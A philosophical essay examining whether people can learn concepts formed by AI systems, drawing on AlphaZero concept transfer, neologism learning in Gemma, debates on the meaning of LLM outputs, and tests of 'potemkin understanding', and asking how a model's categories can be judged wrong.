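We might understand a machine through a concept that is only similar to its own. Two people can talk about Aristotle even if one thinks of him as Plato's pupil and the other as Alexander's teacher, because their ideas of him are similar enough. One of our concepts might also help by capturing part of a machine's concept, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows.

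When we find neither similarity nor overlap, Cappelen and Dever would look for a concept that plays the same role. For example, someone who knew only statements could treat every "ouch" as short for "I am in pain". He would miss the difference between the two but would still know when someone needed help.

If we interpret someone else's concept through a similar one of our own, we will misunderstand it in the cases where the two differ. A zoologist who assumes that a sailor means the same thing by "fish" as she does will understand him when he talks about cod and herring, but not when he calls a whale a fish. She can discover the difference by asking him whether a whale is a fish. With a machine's concept, we may not know which cases to ask about.

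### Does a new word bring a new concept with it?

Integration would remove this problem, and it can look easy. If an AI system sorts things in a way we have no word for, we could introduce one. Cappelen and Dever invent "gloobish" for things with the feature a system picks out when its red light flashes.

Such a word could depend on the system in two ways. In semantic deference, the system is part of what the word means, so "gloobish" is short for the phrase about the red light. In metasemantic deference (a metasemantics is an account of what makes a word mean what it does), the system only determines which property the word stands for. So if the light flashes for people with a certain undiscovered disease, "gloobish" just means having that disease.

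If engineers had connected the red light to a smoke detector instead, smoky rooms would have been gloobish under semantic deference, but under metasemantic deference the gloobish things would still have been the people with the disease.

Semantic deference is easy but gives us very little. We could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek could then use the word, but they could just as well have quoted the Greek. Likewise, someone who knows only that gloobish things make the light flash has to look at the light to tell whether something is gloobish.

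Metasemantic deference would make the system's concept part of our language, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can always achieve it. Deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more than we do, and an AI system may not know anything in the ordinary sense. Deference may not give words their meaning between people and machines, even if it does among people.

Even if we succeeded, we might only be able to refer to the property, as many people refer to quarks without knowing what would count as evidence of one. To use a machine's concept in judgments and inferences, a learner needs practice with examples, and chess players have tried this.

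### How researchers looked for new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first described an attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and published a later version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

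AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the result, with a search through possible continuations. The search ranks these continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity that distinguishes the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

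Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after move t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the worse line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, so minimizing it favours directions that involve few neurons. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

A v made only of zeros would meet these conditions, so suppose we also require the preferred line to score at least 1 higher. Take a layer with two neurons, with activations (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the worse one. The direction (0.5, 0) gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and its ‖v‖₁ is 0.5. The direction (0, −1) also gives a difference of 1, but its ‖v‖₁ is 1, so the method would choose (0.5, 0). Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several worse lines that branched off at different moves, which makes v less likely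 to pick up noise or mix several ideas.

This produces many directions, including some for ideas that people already know and some that fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since anything that separates these versions must have come late in training.

Next, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected more positions that met the conditions for v. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, students improved more after studying positions for one concept than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

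The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in its activity for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector v from the same number of directions from each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

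The novelty filter tests what happens in human games, which can differ from what humans know. Grandmasters might understand an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, because almost any complex chess idea is related to a familiar one.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who had won world championship titles took part. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

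| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. For the fourth grandmaster, the paper gives a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

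Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it has to be at least about 0.3 across concepts, however the gains were spread. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence.

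The experiment also lacked a control group. Some grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or only to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. The researchers mention this possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players because they look for moves that aren't obvious anyway. They also note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and call the study a proof of concept.

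One example shows what people could learn from AlphaZero. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

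The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. The player called a move in another of its puzzles useful but "not natural". The researchers describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to improve the position of one's pieces over the long term. They admit that this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common. So if the player did learn the concept, he or she learned it from examples without an adequate definition, much as most of us learned the concept of a game.

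### What the players and AlphaZero already shared

A grandmaster looking at a puzzle sees everything on the board that AlphaZero receives as input. Both follow the same rules, so the player can work out what each move in AlphaZero's continuation allows and prevents. They also share a measure of success, so when AlphaZero makes a move that looks pointless, the player can follow the line until the advantage appears rather than trust that the move was good.

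AlphaZero and human players probably shared many concepts as well. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in the network, although its training didn't reward it for resembling people. The overlap may not extend to every layer of such a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program, a grandmaster-level transformer, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers the figure fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers might use concepts that people lack, or they might encode the familiar ones in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't detect.

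Schut and colleagues also chose learners who were likely to succeed. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what lies just beyond what they can do alone. By that standard, the right learners for AlphaZero's concepts might be world champions. And they taught only concepts that another network had learned from examples. For both reasons, we can't infer from their result what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

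The imagined system that links some hospital patients, a flock of birds and an area of high pressure to early deaths would be harder to learn from. We could study its examples as the grandmasters studied theirs, but we wouldn't know which facts about the birds it had used, and we would have no sequence of moves to follow until the point became clear. We might have to wait years to learn whether it had classified a new case usefully. Chess shows that people can probably learn some concepts from a machine when they share as much with it as the grandmasters did, but it is an unusually favourable case.

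### New words for language models

Language models and people share a language, and Hewitt and colleagues propose to build on it by inventing words. Their method, neologism learning, adds a new token to a model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers. Researchers put the token into ordinary requests and pair each request with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training then adjusts the token's numbers to make the preferred answers more probable. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't used.

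They first tried this with length. When they asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, its answers never met the limits. They then trained a new word to replace "ensure" in "ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", using 700 instructions with answers of the right and wrong length. With the new word, many more answers met the limits. In one example, the original model's tiramisu recipe fell 344 words short of the 600-word minimum. With the new word, the model wrote a recipe of the required length, partly by adding a warning about using too little powdered sugar, although powdered sugar wasn't among the ingredients.

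A second new word stood for variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random has a 69 per cent chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰) of finding the right number within ten guesses, and more than 99 per cent within forty. Gemma's chance was only about 20 per cent after a hundred guesses, because it nearly always chose 5 or 7. To train the new word, the researchers had a larger model write several different answers to each instruction, and rewarded Gemma for preferring the next new answer to the previous one. Gemma's guesses then became much more varied, although the training had not included guessing numbers.

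In both experiments, people already had the concepts of length and variety, and the new words got the model to act on them. A third experiment started with the model's own judgments instead. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, and trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Their printed example of a good answer is an effusive recipe, and their example of a bad one is a refusal to give unsafe recipes. A reader can learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, which is a useful fact about the model's concept of a good answer but not nearly enough to learn the concept.

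### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found that models could partly describe such words in plain English. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. One word stood for incorrect answers, and the model described these as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although its training had included no descriptions of the word.

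A model can also make up a description, so the researchers checked each one by putting it into the request in place of the new word. They measured the effect as

share of the gap closed = (x − b)/(t − b)

where b is the model's usual score, t is the score of the answers it was trained on, and x is its score with the description. For example, Gemma's answers were normally 42.9 sentences long, and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, one was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the length to 15.8 sentences, which closes 27.1/41.7, or 65 per cent, of the gap.

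On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap, longer descriptions closed 83 per cent, and the first synonym the model listed closed 25 per cent. A second model, Gemini, wrote the longer descriptions from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions about each word. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the researchers suspect that Gemini may have based its description on how often "like" appeared in those answers rather than on Gemma's statements about the word.

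Another limit of the check is that a false date stated with confidence and a random string of letters can both count as incorrect answers. In describing the word for incorrect answers, Gemini recommended random characters, misspellings and refusals, and its description closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word itself did. The description clearly produces bad answers, but the score doesn't show that they are bad in the same way as the answers used to train the word.

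"Lack" also worked on Gemini, whose typical answer fell from 37 sentences to 4, yet hardly any English speaker would take a request for a "lack" answer as a request for a short one. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A description can therefore pass the check without helping a person, because the check tests only how the description affects a model.

### What would show that a person has the concept?

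In their first paper, Hewitt and colleagues grant that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean that we understand it. Someone can get effusive recipes from Gemma without understanding what "good" means for the model, just as they can turn on a light without understanding electricity. Hewitt and colleagues think a new word helps because we can combine it with others. For example, Gemma responded sensibly to "extremely not good" in its own sense of "good", though nobody had trained it on the negative. People may well come to grasp a word by using it in many combinations, as children do with most words. But evidence that a person has grasped it has to come from what that person can do, and these experiments tested only models.

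Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for a concept close to one that people lack, that of answers Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With the word, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28 per cent when it was given five examples instead. So one model can learn to follow a distinction drawn by another. To test whether people can too, researchers could give them the same examples and ask which of two new answers Gemini would rate as more probable.

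Someone who has learned the concept should be able to sort new cases without the machine's help. Some of those cases must be ones that the machine's concept and the nearest human concept classify differently. A test of cod, herring and cows would not show whether the zoologist had learned the sailor's concept of fish, since her own concept sorts them the same way. If people think Gemini favours short answers, the test should include long answers to which it assigns a high probability and short ones to which it assigns a low probability. Learners should also be able to write new answers that fit the concept, because someone can sort well by relying on a superficial clue.

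Such a test would need two control groups, one that studies unrelated examples and one that receives only the best available description in words. If people who studied the right examples did no better than those who read the description, we would have no evidence that they had learned more than a bridge. The groups would also need to be fairly large. Suppose half of the grandmasters' gain came from practice alone, so that a control group would have solved 36 per cent of the new puzzles, compared with the grandmasters' 47 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level, researchers would need about 300 answers from each group, even if every answer were independent of the others. There are too few world champions for a test of that size, but many people could judge pairs of answers from a language model.

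## When can a model's concept be called wrong?

People who learned to sort answers as Gemini does could predict which ones it would rate as probable and still think it sorts them badly. To defend that opinion, they would need a standard for judging its categories. Some philosophers think that a language model's outputs don't mean anything, and therefore that no standard could apply.

### Do a model's words mean anything?

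In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. If both claims are true, "whales are fish" is meaningless when a model outputs it, so it can't be false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she sees something in the window and takes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation would have made her statement true. They extend the argument to words in general, since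 any sound could have meant something else and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions.

Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the piece of equipment. Her intention need not be a conscious thought, as long as the concept of the animal led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model has nothing like this. Its tokens often don't match units of meaning, the same type of network can learn protein sequences as well as sentences, and training rewards it only for predicting tokens. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket.

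That last claim is true only of the model's input, because later layers revise a word's numbers to fit its context, as they do with "bank". The internal activity that leads to "bat" in an answer about flying mammals can differ from the activity that leads to it in an answer about cricket, much as Sita's two concepts differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any list of numbers has endless interpretations, so nothing makes this one about animals. But we could say the same about the activity of Sita's neurons. The dispute is then about how any internal state comes to be about something, and ambiguous words no longer give a special reason to doubt models.

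Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs are so useful. They compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. We read a meaning into the trail, which they call "ersatz meaning", and we can learn from outputs read this way. But a reading we can learn from can also mislead us. A nurse who acts on the answer that 9.11 milligrams is more than 9.9 has good reason to complain, whether or not the model meant anything by it.

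### Can a model borrow its meanings?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a rival account by Mandelkern and Linzen, in which words get their meaning from a community of speakers. In one example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model gets its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a borrower has to intend to use the word as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it for the emperor.

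Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, tries to do without the intention to take part in a particular naming practice. He starts from Gareth Evans's distinction between producers, who have direct dealings with the bearer of a name and can add to what people know about him, and consumers, who rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that speakers must have this intention, so Grindrod has to drop that part of Evans's account.

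Grindrod finds further support in Ruth Millikan's theory that a word means what it does because of its history. People keep reproducing the word because it is useful to speakers and hearers. The ant's trail is not part of that history, since its shape is a coincidence, but Grindrod argues that a model's output is, because the model produces "bat" where it does as a result of how people have used the word.

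He admits that ambiguous words, and words like "that", whose reference changes with the occasion, need much more work. But even if he is completely right, we learn only that "fish" in a model's output has its English meaning, not which animals the model groups together internally.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers internal states directly. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the relations between the cells match the relations between the places. Scientists have proposed that rats use this match to plan routes, much as we use a map. For a match to count as representation, Williams requires that the system exploit it, because matches are everywhere. Distances in a frog's brain, for example, might match the distances between some asteroids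 by chance. To exploit a match, the system's later processing must depend on the internal structure, and its success must depend on how closely that structure matches what it supposedly represents.

Language models show some evidence of both. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo and others changed a model's answer from a country to its capital by adding one list of numbers to the model's internal activity. The same list worked for Poland, China and Somalia, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. In another experiment, Chen and others shifted models' internal activity for a city away from the city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country.

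However, Chen and others didn't test whether the models instead rely on which words occur together. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so word statistics and political geography sometimes differ. Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal structure to match each more closely and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. Until researchers do this, we have a reasonable account of how a model could represent places but no proof that it does.

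### When Claude called itself a bridge

If a feature represented whatever activated it, it could never be active for the wrong thing, so we could never say that the model had mistaken one thing for another. For this reason, many philosophers hold that having a concept requires a difference between correct and incorrect use. As Beckmann and Queloz put it, this difference must also be independent enough of what seems correct to the individual user.

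Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Claude, which normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence without a physical form but claimed under steering to be the Golden Gate Bridge. They count this claim as a misapplication of the term.

They mention two views of what makes this a mistake. On the first, it is enough that other people can assess how someone uses a term, and anyone who knows English can tell that a computer program is not a bridge. On the second, an internal state can be mistaken if its function is to represent something. A frog's tongue has the function of catching flies because catching flies helped earlier frogs survive, so a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training gives a model's internal states functions in a similar way, because it keeps the states that improve the model's results. If training kept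 the bridge feature because it helped predict text about the bridge, the feature is wrong when it activates for something else.

Both views count the steered answer as a mistake, but researchers caused it by forcing the feature to be active. If a patient sees a face that isn't there because a surgeon is stimulating her brain, we don't conclude that she is bad at recognising faces. Similarly, the experiment doesn't show that Claude's concept of the bridge is faulty, or that Claude would misapply it without the intervention.

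A photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also a red suspension bridge, would be a better test. If the feature became fully active for the photograph, we would have to know its function before calling this an error. The model would have misapplied its concept if training kept the feature because it helped with the Golden Gate Bridge, but would have correctly applied a broader concept if training kept it because it helped with red suspension bridges in general.

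Williams gives an example where the type of training changes what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. Most people would still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model with only pre-training would succeed by answering "Warsaw", because its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks that if developers had also trained it on human ratings of its answers' honesty and helpfulness, its task would include getting the facts right, and "Warsaw" would be a failure.

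This is plausible, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would have preferred "Warsaw" as well. We could therefore describe the model's task as giving answers that raters believe, and we might not be able to tell from its training history which description is right. Grindrod has a different doubt about fine-tuning. It contributes relatively little to what models can do, so he finds it odd that it should determine whether they mean anything. His objection is less of a problem for Williams, who uses fine-tuning mainly to decide what counts as success.

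### Holding a model to English

When a model answers in English, people understand its words as English, so we can judge its answers by what those words mean. If it lists spiders as insects in a biology quiz, it is wrong, even if it does so consistently.

By this standard, we can judge only how the model applies the word. Suppose the model has an internal category of small crawling animals with jointed legs, and outputs "insect" for all of them. Its error is pairing that word with that category. The category itself might be useful to someone who wants to keep small animals out of the kitchen. We can't use this standard to judge whether the category is a good one, because it assumes the concepts of English speakers without testing them. Those concepts have also changed over time, as when English speakers stopped classing the whale as a fish, which many once did.

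The truth of some English sentences also depends on the conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if we compare him with other boys his age, but false if we compare him with people in general. They think the speaker's intention generally settles which comparison is relevant, so when a model uses "tall", the comparison remains open unless the user's prompt supplies it, as prompts often do. If a father asks whether his son is tall for his age and a model answers "yes, quite tall", we can check the answer against a growth chart without deciding whether the model intended anything.

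### Can a category fail the task it was built for?

A category's purpose can give us a reason to reject the category itself. Suppose a company wants to stop its assistant from giving advice that could injure people. Employees train a filter on examples of harmful advice, including advice that leads to cuts, burns and poisonings, but nobody thinks of hearing loss. The filter then lets through a plan to practise the drums next to a loudspeaker for six hours a day.

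If the filter blocks advice that leads to cuts, burns and poisoning but never advice that leads to hearing loss, it applies its category consistently. But the category leaves out something people count as an injury, so the filter fails at the task the company built it for. Wittgenstein's view that nothing outside the rules of grammar can make them right or wrong doesn't exempt the filter from this criticism, because the company can identify a damaged ear without using the filter's category.

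One could also say that the filter has the ordinary concept of harm and misapplies it to ears. The company's intention supports this description, but the examples that shaped the filter suggest that it has a narrower category. Testing the filter on different descriptions of hearing loss would help us decide. If it misses all of them, it probably has the narrower category. If it misses only some, such as those that mention drums, misapplication is more likely.

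A category can also serve a bad purpose well. A company might train a model to pick out customers who are unlikely to complain so that it can overcharge them. Those customers would have good reason to object to the category even if it worked exactly as the company intended.

### What do new cases show?

We can also test a category on cases that played no part in forming it. One example comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, every grid has three rows of three cells. Each row of the first grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of that whole row in the second grid.

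*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compares two programs that generate more examples of this puzzle. One makes only three-by-three grids. The other allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the grey cell. Both rules fit all the original examples. For a grid nine cells wide with a grey cell in the fifth column, the broader rule gives an answer, but the narrower rule, which covers only the first, second and third cells, doesn't. Beger and colleagues therefore mark answers against one chosen rule, and warn that an answer they count as wrong may fit another rule that explains the examples equally well.

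We can settle the matter for a puzzle by asking its author, but for patients or emeralds we have to wait for new cases, and these test predictions rather than concepts. Suppose a model puts certain patients in one group and predicts that a drug will help them all. If the drug helps only half, the prediction was false, but the model may have sorted every patient correctly by its own standard. Likewise, the people who said "grue" made a false prediction when their emerald turned out to be green, but they may have applied the word correctly by their own standard.

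We have a reason to give up the category if predictions based on it keep failing while predictions based on a different category succeed. New cases can therefore count against a concept, but only by adding to a record of failures that a rival concept avoids. A believer in naturalness would add that the rival succeeds because it matches a real division in the world. Doctors could switch to the rival without deciding whether that is true, because they want to know whom the drug will help.

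### Models that can define a concept but not use it

A model can often state the standard for a concept, and researchers can then test whether it follows that standard. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write lines that followed it. When asked about its own lines, it correctly identified them as not rhyming. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were only facades.

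They start from the question of why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every string of text the interpretation accepts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other string. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

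if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose the only mistake people ever made about haikus was to think that the middle line had eight. One correct haiku would then be a keystone, because anyone who accepted it would have the right concept. But a model might make a mistake that people don't, such as rejecting correct haikus only when they are about winter. It would accept a correct haiku about frogs and still have the wrong concept.

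Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the central test of understanding a concept. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions and 40 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

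The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing. The rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing gives a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models classified about 27 per cent of the examples wrongly, not 55 per cent.

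Mancoridis and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model had a consistent but different concept or no consistent concept. They asked models to produce examples and counterexamples of a concept, and then asked in a separate conversation whether each one fitted it. On average, the models' judgements contradicted their earlier answers in about 11 per cent of cases. The reported score is 0.22 because the researchers again doubled the share of disagreements.

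| Model | Examples classified wrongly | Disagreed with its own examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% |

These three models classified about equally well, but their mistakes may be of different kinds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often contradicted themselves, so their mistakes are hard to explain as the consistent use of a different concept. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, so it may have had settled concepts different from those of the people who labelled the examples. But it may also have produced easy examples that it could recognise later, so we would need to test its consistency on borderline cases.

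In a further test, models that had answered one question on a topic correctly wrote new questions on it, answered them, and graded their own answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then disagreed with its own answer. When this happens, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate they obtained, 0.62, a lower bound on misunderstanding. But a single mistake doesn't show that a model has misunderstood a concept, because someone who loses count of the generations in a family tree can still know what a cousin is.

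The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but they support this with examples of mistakes they think people wouldn't make, rather than with people's scores on the same tasks. Many of us could define a Shakespearean sonnet and fail to write one. They accept that a definition may not be enough, and also tried requiring several correct classifications for a model to pass. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on later questions. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would do that in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

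These models are also old. Beger and colleagues applied the same idea to five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using 400 ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for its rule, judge five examples, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles, but passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 per cent.

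Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. More tellingly, models often contradicted a rule for which they had written a correct program. They were also inconsistent between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of these were the same. Most models ran at low reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning. Again, we don't know how people would do, because Beger and colleagues checked only that members of their team could solve their new puzzles, not that they could pass the five other tests.

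Both studies test whether a model applies a concept as other people, or the author of a puzzle, intended, so neither shows that a model has a bad concept. If a model misclassifies haikus, for example, that gives us no reason to stop sorting poems into haikus and other kinds.

### Whose needs should a category serve?

In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Queloz proposes a way of judging concepts themselves. He asks which concepts we need, given our concerns and circumstances, rather than which are absolutely the best. This lets him criticise a concept without claiming there is one correct way to divide up the world.

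People can need something that nobody set out to provide, so a need is different from a purpose. The company with the filter may only have wanted to avoid lawsuits. If no drummer ever sued, the filter would serve that purpose, but its users would still need a category of harm that included hearing loss.

Which category serves patients best can depend on how many calls nurses can make, even when the patients' need stays the same. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 messages from patients every day, 50 of them urgent, and uses a model to decide which patients a nurse should call. The model could use a narrow category of urgent messages that picks out 40, of which 35 really are urgent, or a broad one that picks out 200, of which 49 are. If the nurses can make only 60 calls, the narrow category is better, because they can call everyone in it and reach 35 urgent patients. With the broad category,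 they would have to choose 60 of the 200 messages, and if they chose at random, they would reach only about 15 urgent patients. If the hospital hired enough nurses to make 200 calls, the broad category would be better, because they could reach 49.

The people involved can also need different things. The hospital's managers need a category that keeps costs down, the nurses need one they can explain to a worried caller, and a patient with chest pain needs one that includes him. The model probably has no such need, because nothing obviously goes well or badly for it when it sorts a message.

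The patients' needs should count at least as much as the hospital's. The hospital's choice to rely on the model might be a reason to count its needs, but the patients didn't choose the model, and they have the most to lose if it sorts them wrongly. This doesn't settle how to weigh one patient against another, which doctors had to do long before they had language models. A broader category helps someone with unusual symptoms but makes others wait longer.

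The choice is harder when millions of people use a model. A toxicologist needs to discuss doses that a filter should perhaps keep from a distressed teenager, so no single category of harm will suit both. Developers could give them different filters, but only if they knew who was asking. They would also need to hear from people the category fails, but a patient whose urgent message never reached a nurse may not know that a model sorted it.
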